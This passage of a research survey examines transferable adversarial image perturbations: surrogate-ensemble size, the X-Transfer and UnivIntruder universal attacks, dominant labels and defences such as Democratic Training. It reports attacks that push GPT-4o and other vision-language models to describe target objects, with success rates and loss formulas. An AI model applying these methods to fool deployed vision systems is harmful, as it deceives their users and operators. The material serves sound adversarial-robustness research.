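Gradient conflict, as Liu's group calls it, is a bigger problem in large ensembles than in small ones. The group measured the length of the averaged gradient after ten steps of the plain momentum attack, using 1 to 30 surrogates. As they added models, the length shrank towards zero and the optimisation stalled. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinary networks point in more or less random directions and so cancel out when averaged.

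Other measurements support the conjecture. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* reports an average cosine of only about 0.006 between the gradients of three surrogates. The average of T orthogonal gradients of equal length is 1/√T as long as each of them. A step's progress on each surrogate shrinks by the same factor, from the half calculated earlier for four surrogates to an eighth for 64.

Some of this cancellation helps transfer, for the reasons given in the last section, but it slows progress on the surrogates. SVRE and CWA, which combine gradients without plain averaging, avoided the stall. Success followed the logarithmic law only with methods of this kind.

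The plain momentum attack's success still rose with the size of the ensemble, though it stayed below that of the other methods. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, the success rate of the same attack with averaged logits rises from 72.6% with four surrogates to 93.2% with twenty. Those attacks are untargeted, have twice the budget and use only convolutional surrogates, all of which may make conflict less harmful.

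### Defended and multimodal targets

Larger ensembles also helped against six defended models. Liu and colleagues report that going from the smallest ensemble to the largest brought gains of more than 70% against a denoiser that cleans images before classification, more than 30% against DiffPure, which cleans them with a diffusion model, and more than 20% against two adversarially trained networks. Those two networks use training methods from 2016 and 2017, so the result is weak evidence about stronger adversarial training.

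For multimodal chatbots, the group replaced the classifiers with 12 CLIP image encoders and pushed each photograph towards a picture of the target object. At ε = 16/255, GPT-4o, a 2024 commercial model since replaced by newer ones, mentioned the object in 99% of cases for "cat" and 52% for "car". At 8/255, the rates fell to 58% and 22%. The headline success rate of more than 90% on GPT-4o holds for only three of the five target classes, and only at 16/255.

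### Universal perturbations from a pool of encoders

Huang and colleagues (ICML 2025) tested large ensembles on universal perturbations. Their surrogates are CLIP image encoders, which turn an image into a vector called an embedding. Their attack, X-Transfer, optimises δ to minimise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and perturbed images. This loss uses no class labels, so the same loss works for encoders with different architectures, embedding sizes and training methods.

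Computing gradients for 64 large encoders at every step would be slow. X-Transfer therefore uses only k of the N encoders in its pool at a time, and picks those with the highest scores:

scoreᵢ = Rᵢ + √( 2 ln n / nᵢ )

Rᵢ is a moving average of the loss on encoder i. It is high when the perturbed images still have nearly the same embeddings as the clean ones, so δ does not yet fool the encoder. nᵢ counts how often the attack has picked encoder i, and n is the total number of picks. The second term raises the score of encoders that the attack has rarely tried, whose Rᵢ may be out of date. The formula comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown payouts.

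Suppose the pool has 16 encoders, and the similarity stays 0.1 higher on one of them than on the rest. One pass through ImageNet takes about 1,250 steps, or 5,000 picks with k = 4. The scores balance when the attack has picked the difficult encoder about 800 times and each of the others about 280 times. Like min-max weighting, the rule shifts effort towards surrogates that are harder to attack, but it also saves computation, because X-Transfer uses only the k selected encoders at each step.

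With the pool of 16 encoders, using one per step took 0.3 GPU-days, compared with 8.0 for using all 16 at every step. The two perturbations transferred about equally well.

The table shows how transfer changes with pool size at ε = 12/255. All figures are relative losses in score, in percent. The classification figures are averages over eight datasets and nine encoders outside the pools. Each captioning and question-answering figure is an average over four vision-language models and two datasets, calculated from Huang and colleagues' separate results.

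| Encoders in pool | Used per step | Classification | Captioning | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 21.4 |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2 | 30.1 | 28.6 |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6 | 34.8 | 36.9 |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6 | 40.7 | 35.6 |

Increasing the number of encoders from 1 to 16 adds 20.8 points to the classification figure, an average of 5.2 points per doubling. The next doubling adds 4.4 points and the last adds 2.0. Under a logarithmic law, each doubling would add the same amount, so returns diminish faster here than in the image-specific study.

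Part of the slowdown comes from datasets with little room left for improvement. A perturbation that makes a model classify every CIFAR-10 image as the same class still leaves a tenth of them correct, so for an encoder with 90% clean accuracy the relative loss would be about 89%. The pool of 16 already reaches 86.6%. However, the last doubling also adds little on the five datasets where success is lowest, where the gain per doubling is 6.3 points up to 16 encoders, 7.1 points from 16 to 32, and 2.8 points from 32 to 64. In the targeted version of the attack, the last doubling raises the average success rate by 0.7 points, from 79.7% to 80.4%.

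Captioning shows no such slowdown, but question answering gets slightly worse. The largest pool does worse than the middle one in 5 of the 16 tests on vision-language models. All five are question-answering tests, and four use VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs. The VizWiz figure falls from 45.6% to 40.3% on LLaVA and from 6.8% to 4.0% on MiniGPT-4, which is less than half of what the best competing perturbation achieves there. The VizWiz drop is unlikely to be chance because it appears on four models, but the cause is unclear.

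The pools differ in more than size. The larger pools use more encoders per step, though this probably matters little, since in the smallest pool one encoder per step worked about as well as 16. They also contain larger encoders and encoders more closely related to the targets. For example, one target is a MetaCLIP encoder, and only the pool of 64 includes others trained on MetaCLIP data.

The number of encoders also overstates how much independent information a pool contains, because near-duplicates, like the exact copies in the last section, add to N but bring little that is new. To judge by their names, the pool of 32 includes three pairs of encoders, each from a single training run, saved one epoch apart. The pool of 64 keeps those pairs and adds two more versions of a ConvNeXt encoder already in the smaller pool.

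Huang and colleagues report that larger pools also help with perturbations without a hard cap, but those tests don't isolate the effect of pool size. For a universal patch, the average success rate rises from 55.9% with 32 encoders to 96.0% with 64. The attack penalises the area of the patch, and the penalty is half as strong for the largest pool, so the patch can be larger. The penalty on the size of ℓ2 perturbations weakens in the same way.

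### The number of encoders and the choice between them

X-Transfer changes both how many encoders the attack uses and which ones it favours. An ablation on the pool of 16 encoders separates these two effects. Random selection at each step gives an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the scoring formula. A simpler rule, which picks the hardest encoders half the time and random ones otherwise, reaches 69.0%.

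Huang and colleagues' results count against their conclusion that preferring the encoders not yet fooled is the main reason the attack succeeds. Random selection from the pool gains 18.5 points over a single encoder, and the preference adds only 2.3. The choice of training images has a larger effect than the preference, since replacing ImageNet with the COCO photographs lowers success by 3.8 points.

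More encoders do not help every attack. When Huang and colleagues combined the same pool of 16 with the loss function of ETU, an earlier universal attack on CLIP, the average success rate was 48.2%, compared with 49.8% for ETU's own perturbation, which was made on a single encoder. The 49.8% may include one white-box result, because ETU's surrogate is also among the nine targets. ETU's loss was designed specifically for CLIP, and the plainer loss on embeddings worked much better with the pool.

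The type of encoder matters too. In tests with one architecture at a time, none produced perturbations that transferred well to all the others. Perturbations made on ResNets did poorly against vision transformers, while those made on transformers also worked on ResNets. X-Transfer picked transformers most often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to transformers being harder to fool.

A single CLIP encoder does almost as well as an older ensemble. Meta-UAP, which Weng's group published in 2024, uses the same three ImageNet classifiers as the group's earlier work. Its better version reaches 50.8% on the nine CLIP targets, compared with 48.4% for X-Transfer's loss on a single CLIP encoder. The single encoder has the advantage of being the same kind of model as the targets.

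Differences in budget may also affect the comparison with Meta-UAP. Huang and colleagues used existing perturbations or generated them with the original code, and they list the surrogates behind each one but not its budget. They took their own budget of 12/255 from the papers on ETU and C-PGC, another attack on CLIP, so those two probably use it too. Weng's group used 10/255 in the work described earlier. If Meta-UAP also has that budget, the single encoder is further behind than the figures show, and X-Transfer's lead over Meta-UAP comes partly from a larger limit on the change to each pixel. The comparisons between pools are unaffected because those perturbations all come from the same set-up.

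A large pool of surrogate models did not overcome adversarial training. X-Transfer's universal perturbations had success rates of only 13.4% and 6.6% against two CLIP encoders fine-tuned on adversarially perturbed images.

### Changing the surrogates at every step

The Selective Ensemble Attack, from *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, is an image-specific attack that closely resembles X-Transfer with random selection. It draws four of 20 convolutional networks at random for each of its ten steps and averages their logits. The table compares it with using the same four networks throughout and with using all 20 at every step, which takes five times as much computation. The figures are untargeted success rates at ε = 16/255, averaged over eight targets (two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defences).

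| Basic attack | Same four | Four of 20, changing | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 72.6 | 88.4 | 93.2 |
| Shifted copies of the image | 79.0 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| Random resizing and padding | 86.5 | 90.6 | 96.8 |
| Random frequency changes | 92.6 | 95.9 | 97.7 |

With momentum, changing the surrogates achieves about three quarters of the gain from using all 20, with a fifth of the computation. It also beats SVRE, AdaEA, SMER and CWA, which are more elaborate ways of merging the same four networks. These methods reached between 73.2% and 80.4%, and all took longer to run. However, they had access to only four networks, so the comparison is fair in computation but not in the models available.

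In a smaller test with three networks per step, adding a fourth to the rotation raised success on the defences from 30.8% to 35.1%. Using all four at every step raised it to 35.2%, so using the same surrogates at every step wastes computation.

As in X-Transfer, selecting networks cleverly helped little. With two networks per step, a rule that learned which ones to pick reached 83.0%, against 83.5% for random draws. Drawing at random without repeats did best, at 85.5%, because it guarantees that every network is used.

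Success kept rising as the pool grew from 4 networks to 40, but more slowly beyond 20. The slowdown may be due more to the short length of the attack than to additional models being less useful. The attack makes only ten random draws of four networks, which on average cover about 18 different networks in a pool of 20 and about 26 in a pool of 40. X-Transfer takes over a thousand steps, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

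The paper also compares ensembles of equal size that differ in variety, which the experiments in the last section did not do. It attacks either four networks from one family or one network from each of four families, using momentum and averaged logits. The VGG and DenseNet ensembles each contain one of the eight targets, so the averages here leave out the two convolutional targets and cover only the transformers and the defences.

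| Four surrogates | Average over six targets |
|---|---|
| VGG only | 55.2 |
| ResNet only | 65.6 |
| Dual-path networks only | 67.4 |
| DenseNet only | 69.9 |
| One of each | 71.9 |

The mixed ensemble does best, beating the average single-family ensemble by more than seven points. But it beats the DenseNet ensemble by only two points, while the DenseNet ensemble beats the VGG ensemble by almost 15. Mixing families helps here mainly because it avoids the risk of relying on a poor one.

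### One surrogate in place of several

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* makes targeted universal perturbations with a single CLIP model, without access to the data on which the target networks were trained. Its attack, UnivIntruder, compares the direction in which δ moves an image's embedding with directions between texts. Write Φ for CLIP's image encoder and Ψ for its text encoder, and let y be the clean image's own label. The directions are

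d = Φ(perturbed image) − Φ(clean image), u_c = Ψ(c) − Ψ(y)

for every class name c. The attack minimises

−log( exp(cos(d, u_t)) / Σ_c exp(cos(d, u_c)) )

where t is the target class. The loss falls as δ moves the embedding towards the target's name and away from the names of the other classes. Before each step, the attack also rotates, rescales, shifts and sometimes flips the perturbed image, and blanks out three rectangles at random.

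The closest multi-surrogate competitor is CleanSheet, a universal attack that trains several small convolutional networks on the target's own training data. The table gives success rates for making target networks classify ImageNet images as "hen". Each average covers seven families of target networks, including four not listed.

| Target family | CleanSheet, several surrogates | UnivIntruder, one CLIP model |
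|---|---|---|
| VGG | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| ViT | 24.7 | 63.4 |
| Swin | 27.6 | 40.8 |
| Average of seven families | 52.9 | 69.7 |

The two attacks perform about equally on VGG networks, which resemble CleanSheet's surrogates. The attack built on a single CLIP model, a transformer trained on about two billion captioned images, does much better on transformers. A well-chosen surrogate can therefore replace several weaker ones that all transfer poorly to the same kind of model.

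The choice of model explains only part of this result. Two other targeted attacks, FFT and CGNC, compute a separate perturbation for each image. Their success rates average 65.3% and 66.9% with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the surrogate, but only 11.2% and 28.2% with CLIP. UnivIntruder also depends heavily on its random transformations. Its success rate on ResNets falls from 77.6% to 2.4% without them, and to 20.4% without the names of the other classes.

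The importance of the transformations suggests how one model can replace several. When an image is rotated and partly hidden, the network computes a slightly different function of the original pixels, so random transformations produce related surrogates from a single set of weights. The results for the Selective Ensemble Attack fit this explanation. Changing the surrogates adds 15.8 points to the plain momentum attack, but only 3.3 points to the attack that already gets some of this variety from random frequency changes to the image.

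These success rates are not comparable with X-Transfer's, because UnivIntruder's default budget is 32/255, almost three times as large. On CIFAR-10, halving it to 16/255 lowered the success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%. The comparison with CleanSheet doesn't isolate the effect of the number of surrogates either, because the attack method and the training data also differ. In X-Transfer's cleaner comparison, a pool of 16 encoders beats a single one by more than 20 points.

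An attack that relies on one surrogate also depends heavily on which surrogate is chosen. UnivIntruder's average success rate falls from 69.7% with CLIP to 51.5% with SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss. Success drops by only three points on VGG networks but from 63.4% to 14.7% on vision transformers. ImageBind, which also handles sound and other kinds of data, averages 65.0% but beats CLIP by more than ten points on VGG networks. The best single surrogate therefore depends on the target model, which a black-box attacker may not know.

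## Why a universal perturbation favours some classes

An untargeted universal perturbation sends most images to the same few classes, even though the attack's goal doesn't favour any wrong class over another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed this when they introduced universal perturbations. For GoogLeNet, they drew a graph with one node per class and an arrow from class i to class j if the perturbation moved most images of class i to class j. The graph split into separate clusters, and in each cluster almost all the arrows pointed to a single class, which they called a dominant label.

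Later attacks send even more of the images to a single class. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* describes a perturbation that changes 97.4% of VGG-16's predictions and sends 90.1% of all ImageNet validation images to "brain coral". *FG-UAP* (2022) describes an attack that turns an image's last-layer features away from their original direction. Across nine networks, the share of perturbed images in the most common class ranges from 35% on AlexNet to 93% on VGG-16 and VGG-19, while an average class gets 0.1% of clean images. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) also reports dominant labels on the small Pascal VOC collection, although many images there move to a related class, such as from cat to dog.

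### Large regions or a strong feature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from most photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested a strong version of this idea, in which a label's share of the perturbed images is proportional to the size of its region. "Brain coral" would then fill about nine tenths of the space, and random noise should push many images into it. They added noise that changed 42.7% of VGG-16's predictions, but the network classified only 50 of the 50,000 images as brain coral, the number expected if every class were equally common.

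Perturbations optimised on images from a single class worked almost as well as those optimised on images from all classes, but the dominant label changed with the class chosen. If a label dominated because of its size, it should not depend on the training images in this way.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues never claimed the shares are proportional. The noise test also doesn't rule out a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the region of a dominant label lies close to most photographs in one shared direction. Random noise would almost never point in that direction in a space with 150,000 dimensions. But this version adds little to the observation that a universal perturbation exists.

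Targeted attacks show that many classes can dominate. *FG-UAP* trained targeted perturbations for ten randomly chosen classes, and each made VGG-16 assign 73% to 84% of images to its target class. The rate reached 94% when the target was "brain coral", the class that dominated under the paper's untargeted attack. The untargeted attack therefore seems to behave like a targeted attack that settles on an easy target class.

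### The perturbation as a feature

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, an earlier paper from Zhang and Benz's group, explains dominance by treating the image and the perturbation as two inputs that compete to determine the network's output. It feeds VGG-19 the image alone, the perturbation alone and their sum, then correlates the logits for the sum with the logits for each part. The part with the higher correlation has more influence on the output.

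The group first checked this measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time that was the photograph whose logits correlated more strongly with the sum's. As expected, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a 0–1 pixel scale kept the logits close to those for the clean image, with a correlation of 0.91.

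When a universal perturbation was aimed at "sea lion", the logits for the perturbed image followed those for the perturbation, and their correlation with the clean image's logits was close to zero. The group concluded that universal perturbations are features and that images behave like noise to them. An untargeted universal perturbation also influenced the logits more than the image did, but by a smaller margin. With image-specific perturbations, the logits for the perturbed image correlated more with those for the clean image, even though the network misclassified the perturbed image. Such a perturbation works only with its own image, so it has little effect on the logits when it is given to the network alone.

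If images are only noise to the perturbation, an attacker should be able to optimise it on almost any photographs, and experiments on GoogLeNet support this. Targeted perturbations made from ImageNet photographs sent 59.9% of ImageNet images to the target class, and those made from three other photograph collections sent 58.9% to 60.0%. Plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well. In later untargeted experiments, Zhang and colleagues reached an average fooling rate of 84.1% with artificial jigsaw patterns and 67.9% with Gaussian noise. The perturbation has to overcome the kind of structure that photographs contain, so calling images "noise" does not mean that any random input can replace them.

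Zhang and colleagues also compared the influence of the image and the perturbation at each layer of VGG-16. In the first few layers, the response to a perturbed image was more similar to the response to the clean image than to the response to the perturbation alone. In most later layers, especially the deepest ones, the reverse was true. In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) found the same shift in VGG-19 using a different similarity measure, and the shift was complete before the final classification layers.

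The perturbation's influence also grew during the optimisation, and the fooling rate rose with it. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because many quantities change steadily while an attack improves. The attack minimises the similarity between the logits for the clean and perturbed images, so the image's declining influence follows directly from the loss. The loss does not include the perturbation's own logits, so it does not directly explain why the perturbed image's logits become more similar to them.

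A more direct test is to optimise for dominance itself by making the logits for the perturbed image match those for the perturbation alone. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the fooling rate on ResNet-152 was 80.2%, ten points lower than with their usual loss, and it also fell on three of the other four networks. But Ye and colleagues reached 94.2% on ResNet-152 with nearly the same objective, so making the perturbation dominate is enough for a strong attack. They ran about 12,500 optimisation steps, while Zhang and colleagues describe runs of 1,000, which may explain much of the difference.

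A universal perturbation can have a high fooling rate without a single dominant label. The *FG-UAP* perturbation for AlexNet has a fooling rate of 97.8%, the same as the one for VGG-19, but AlexNet assigns only 35% of the images to the most common class and 61% to the top five combined.

### Why a shared shift picks one class

A linear classifier shows why a fixed perturbation tends to produce a dominant label. The argument and the arithmetic in the rest of this part are this report's own. Suppose the logit of class k is wₖ·x + bₖ, where wₖ is a list of weights and bₖ a constant. Adding δ gives

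zₖ(x + δ) = zₖ(x) + wₖ·δ.

The last term doesn't depend on x, so δ changes each logit by the same amount on every image. Let j be the class whose logit increases the most. As δ grows, j becomes the top class on more and more images, until the model classifies every image as j. If the constants bₖ are zero, the model also classifies the perturbation alone as j.

In a linear classifier, a universal perturbation δ changes each class's logit by the same amount on every image. Suppose δ raises the logit of class j at least as much as any other. Images already classified as j then keep that label, because j's logit was already the highest and its lead can't shrink. Every universal perturbation therefore leaves at least one class whose images all keep their label, whatever loss the attacker used to make it.

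The last layer of a deep network is usually linear, even though the whole network is not. The same result would therefore follow if δ shifted the last-layer features of every image by the same vector. Real shifts vary between images, so there may be several dominant labels, or none as strong as "brain coral". The measurements in *FG-UAP* still fit the linear explanation well. On all nine networks, the most common label for the perturbed images was the one that the network gave to the perturbation alone.

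### What one dominant label costs

If a perturbation sends every image to class j, images that the model already assigned to j keep their label. With C equally common classes, the fooling rate therefore can't exceed

1 − 1/C,

which is 90% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 99.9% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The attack fails on one whole class in both cases, but this costs ten points on CIFAR-10 and a tenth of a point on ImageNet. If it also failed completely on four more classes, the highest possible rate would fall to 50% on CIFAR-10 but only to 99.5% on ImageNet. Very uneven treatment of classes can thus be almost invisible in an ImageNet average.

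The ceiling matters in practice only when an attack gets close to it. Sending every CIFAR-10 image to one class would give a 90% error rate, and Hayes and Danezis's best result was about five points below that. On ImageNet, other failures are far more important. In one cross-model test by Zhang and colleagues, 1,309 of the 50,000 validation images kept their VGG-16 label. Only 50 of the validation images are brain corals, so they can account for at most about 4% of these failures.

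Most of the other failures come from images that resist universal perturbations in general. Zhang and colleagues made five perturbations for VGG-16 and compared the images on which each one failed. Two of them failed on 1,282 and 1,307 images, with 1,028 in common. If the failures were independent, about 34 would be shared. Failures also overlapped across networks. The perturbations for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, each tested on its own network, failed on 4,745 and 4,890 images, with 2,749 in common, about six times as many as expected by chance. The resistant images tended to have strong edges or repeating patterns.

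Whole classes differ as well. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports an average fooling rate of 46% on VGG-16, but the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. A dominant label can't explain 77 resistant classes. If the attack had reached 46% on all of them, the overall rate would have risen by only two to three and a half points. An attack can therefore be unbalanced in two ways, by sending images to few classes and by fooling some classes much more often than others, and correcting one need not correct the other. (The class-balanced objectives in the next section act on one or both.)

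### Lower entropy in deeper layers

If a universal perturbation acts as a strong feature, it should leave a trace inside the network. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* looks for one in the entropy of each layer's activations. It applies a softmax to the activations of a layer, which turns them into positive numbers pₖ that sum to one, and computes

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ.

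Entropy is highest when all neurons are equally active and falls when a few stand out. With four equally active neurons, H is 1.39. With activations of 2, 0, 0 and 0, it is 0.92.

Sun, Sun and Zhao made targeted perturbations for seven networks and compared clean images, perturbed images and the perturbations alone. In the shallow layers, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In the middle layers, some perturbed images had lower entropy, and in the deepest layers the two groups separated clearly, with the perturbed images close to the perturbation alone. This matches Zhang and colleagues' finding that untargeted perturbations become dominant layer by layer.

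Sun and colleagues take the drop in entropy to mean that a few features dominate the decision. But larger activations would also lower the entropy, even if each neuron kept the same share of the total. Doubling the activations in the example to 4, 0, 0 and 0 reduces H from 0.92 to 0.26. In their comparisons, however, two defences that limit the size of a layer's features barely weakened the attacks, which is some reason to think that size isn't the whole explanation.

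Their defence fine-tunes an existing network to classify low-entropy images correctly. It starts from clean photographs, at most 5% of the training set, and changes each one in small steps that lower the entropy of a deep layer, within a fixed budget. It then minimises

α · (loss on the low-entropy images) + (1 − α) · (loss on the clean images),

using the correct labels for both, where α sets how much weight the low-entropy images get. The network has to learn to give the right answer even when a few features are unusually strong. The defender needs no universal perturbations for this and doesn't have to guess the attacker's target class. The low-entropy changes are themselves image-specific perturbations, so the method is a form of adversarial training with a different loss for making the examples.

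On average, the defence reduced the targeted fooling rate from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised accuracy on perturbed images from 12.6% to 69.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points, and fine-tuning took 19 minutes. The gap in entropy between clean and perturbed images shrank from 16.7% to 0.2%. VGG-19 remained the most vulnerable network, with a targeted fooling rate of 7.7%. After the defence was applied, perturbations made with four other methods, including a small visible patch, succeeded on fewer than 3% of images on average.

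The next table compares the defence with others that Sun and colleagues tested. All values are percentages. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, selective feature regeneration adds repair layers to the network, DensePure removes noise from the image with a generative model, and feature norm suppression limits the size of the features.

| Defence | Targeted fooling rate | Accuracy on perturbed images | Change in clean accuracy |
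|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Democratic Training | 2.8 | 69.3 | −2 |
| Selective feature regeneration | 1.1 | 46.8 | −2.2 |
| TRADES | 2.2 | 81.6 | −11.0 |
| DensePure | 1.0 | 80.2 | −12.1 |
| Feature norm suppression | 62.3 | 14.9 | −1.3 |

TRADES and DensePure give higher accuracy on perturbed images than Democratic Training does, but Democratic Training reduces clean accuracy much less.

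These tests use the same perturbations before and after the repair, so in effect they measure transfer from the original network to a modified copy. Transferred perturbations are easier to defend against than a new attack on the repaired network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the harder test on a simpler defence in 2016. They fine-tuned VGG-F on images with universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the fine-tuned network. The fooling rate dropped only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and it rose to 80.0% after a second round of fine-tuning.

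### Do different models have the same dominant label?

If many networks shared a dominant label, a perturbation would transfer more easily, because the feature that produces the label on the surrogate would also produce it on the target model. If each network has its own dominant label, a perturbation that relies on the surrogate's label is overfitted to the surrogate. Ye and colleagues and *FG-UAP* both list dominant labels for several networks at a budget of 10/255, using the same public pretrained models. The percentages are the share of perturbed images that the network assigns to the dominant label. *FG-UAP* gives class numbers, so its class names in the table come from the standard ImageNet list.

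| Network | Ye and colleagues, ImageNet images | Ye and colleagues, COCO images | *FG-UAP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | sock (84%) | church (85%) | brain coral (93%) |
| VGG-19 | iguana (93%) | iguana (88%) | brain coral (93%) |
| ResNet-152 | theater curtain (84%) | theater curtain (84%) | theater curtain (86%) |
| DenseNet-121 | carton (78%) | theater curtain (74%) | – |

In Ye and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the favoured label differs across all four networks, even between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19. Among the nine networks in *FG-UAP*, GoogLeNet and the two VGGs share the label "brain coral", while the other six (AlexNet, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and three vision transformers) each have a different one. Three networks sharing a label is more overlap than expected by chance among 1,000 classes, but most pairs of networks still have different labels.

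The dominant label also varies within a single network. VGG-16 has three different ones in the table, depending on the attack and the training images. ResNet-152 is the exception, with "theater curtain" in all three columns. Ye and colleagues found the label stable when they repeated a run with the same settings, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the differences.

Sharing a dominant label doesn't seem to improve transfer in the *FG-UAP* results. The perturbations made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 have the same dominant label as GoogLeNet's, but they fool GoogLeNet on only 53.0% and 54.6% of images. Those made on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 have other dominant labels and fool it on 55.8%, 59.7% and 65.4%. In the other direction, GoogLeNet's perturbation changes 76.1% of VGG-16's predictions, while ResNet-152's changes 86.1%. VGG-16 and VGG-19 fool each other on more than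 93% of images, but they have nearly the same architecture, so their shared label may result from that similarity rather than cause the transfer.

These fooling rates don't show which wrong labels the target model gave. No one seems to have published how often a target model gives the surrogate's dominant label to images with an untargeted universal perturbation. The closest evidence comes from targeted perturbations. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* made a perturbation targeting "sea lion" on each of five networks and tested it on the other four. The VGG-19 perturbation moved 44.5% of images to the target class on VGG-16, and the VGG-16 perturbation moved 13.7% on VGG-19. The rates from ResNet-152 to the two VGGs were 1.6% and 1.1%, and the rate for every other pair was below 0.4%. The same perturbations changed 35% to 60% of predictions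 on networks outside the surrogate's family.

The feature that makes one network predict "sea lion" evidently makes most others predict something else, although it still stops them from recognising the original object. The networks' logits for the perturbation alone support this, with a correlation of about 0.5 between the two VGGs but between −0.11 and 0.36 for all other pairs. The higher correlations in Weng and colleagues' ensemble suggest that optimising on several networks together can find features that they respond to more similarly, though the two studies used different networks.

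Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared universal and image-specific perturbations aimed at the same target classes. They used ResNet-18 as the surrogate, ten broad ImageNet classes and an ℓ2 budget of 6. The image-specific perturbations reached the target more often for every class, both on a second ResNet-18 trained from a different random start and on a VGG-16. The comparison included only images that had already fooled the surrogate, so a weaker white-box attack alone doesn't explain the difference.

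Park and colleagues also trained new networks on images whose only link to their labels came from the perturbations. Networks trained with image-specific perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but those trained with universal ones managed only 23.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. Universal perturbations therefore contain less information that other networks can use to recognise a class, even though people can often see parts of the target class in them, such as dog heads or birds. Park and colleagues suggest that untargeted universal perturbations may behave similarly, since they also make networks assign most images to one class, but the study didn't test any.

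*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) argues that a targeted universal perturbation could transfer between networks trained on the same data, because they learn similar features for the target class. In its experiments on image-specific attacks, the method that transferred better also produced perturbations that worked on more of the other images. But the experiments compare only two methods, and the same changes to the optimisation may have caused both improvements. The finding is consistent with Park and colleagues' result, because an image-specific perturbation can transfer better when it is less tied to its own image, while a fully universal one still transfers worse.

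On this evidence, a strong dominant label looks more like overfitting to the surrogate than something that helps the attack transfer to other networks. The transferred effect is usually the loss of the original label, which a perturbation can cause without sending images to the same class on every model.

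## Spreading the attack over classes

If a dominant label is a form of overfitting to the surrogate, a perturbation that spreads its effect over many classes might transfer better. Researchers have built such perturbations, but mostly for other reasons, such as generating many different perturbations or training more robust networks. They also use "balance" to mean several properties, and a perturbation can have one without the others.

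### Three kinds of balance

A training set is balanced if it has the same number of images from every class. Fooling is even if the perturbation changes the label equally often for every original class. Labels are even if the network's predictions for the perturbed images are spread equally over the classes.

*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of evenness in image-specific attacks. The first is how evenly the attack fools the model across classes, measured by the average number of steps it needs to change the label of an image from each class. The second is how evenly the predictions after the attack are spread over the classes, measured by how far their distribution is from uniform.

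A balanced training set is easy to arrange, but it guarantees neither of the other two. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used ten images per class and still found dominant labels. A balanced set doesn't ensure transfer either. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) made universal perturbations for ResNet-152 from balanced training sets of different sizes. The average fooling rate on three unseen networks was 39.5% with one image per class and 67.5% with 50. Since both sets were balanced, the improvement came from having more images.

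The next table uses invented numbers to show that even fooling and even labels do not always occur together. Perturbations A and B come from the same balanced training set. The test set has 100 images of each class, all classified correctly before the attack.

| Class | A: images fooled | A: images given this label | B: images fooled | B: images given this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
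| automobile | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| bird | 90 | 820 | 100 | 100 |
| cat | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| deer | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| dog | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| frog | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| horse | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| ship | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| truck | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

Perturbation A makes the model classify nine tenths of non-bird images as "bird" and nine tenths of bird images as "frog". It fools the model equally often on every class, but "bird" dominates the predictions. Perturbation B makes the model classify each kind of animal as the next one on the list, with horses classified as birds. The model still predicts every label equally often, but the attack never works on the four vehicle classes.

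Entropy puts a number on the spread of labels. If qₖ is the share of perturbed images that the network assigns to class k, then

H = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ.

Here H is the entropy of the predicted labels over many images, whereas the last section used the entropy of a layer's activations. For A, the label shares are 0.82, 0.10 and eight of 0.01 each, so H = 0.76. For B, H = ln 10 = 2.30, the maximum for ten classes. e^H is the number of equally common labels that would give the same entropy, which is about 2.1 for A and 10 for B.

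A perturbation of zero also passes both tests, because it fools 0% of every class and leaves the predicted labels as evenly spread as before. Balance therefore has to be added to an attack loss, and the question is how much this weakens the attack.

The linear classifier from the last section suggests that spreading the attack over classes might reduce the fooling rate very little. There, δ raises each class's logit by a fixed amount, so an image can only move to a class whose logit rises by more than that of its current class. The class with the smallest rise can lose images but never gain any, so the labels can't be perfectly even unless no image changes label. They can be nearly even, though. If every image of class 1 moves to class 2, every image of class 2 to class 3, and so on, while class 10 stays put, the fooling rate is 90%, the same ceiling as with one dominant label, and the entropy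 is 2.16. This only works if the images of each class lie close to the next class and far from the ones after it, and real photographs are unlikely to be arranged so neatly.

### Varied perturbations and varied labels

The generator in *NAG* turns ten random numbers into a universal perturbation, so every draw gives a different one. In training, it minimises the average over images of

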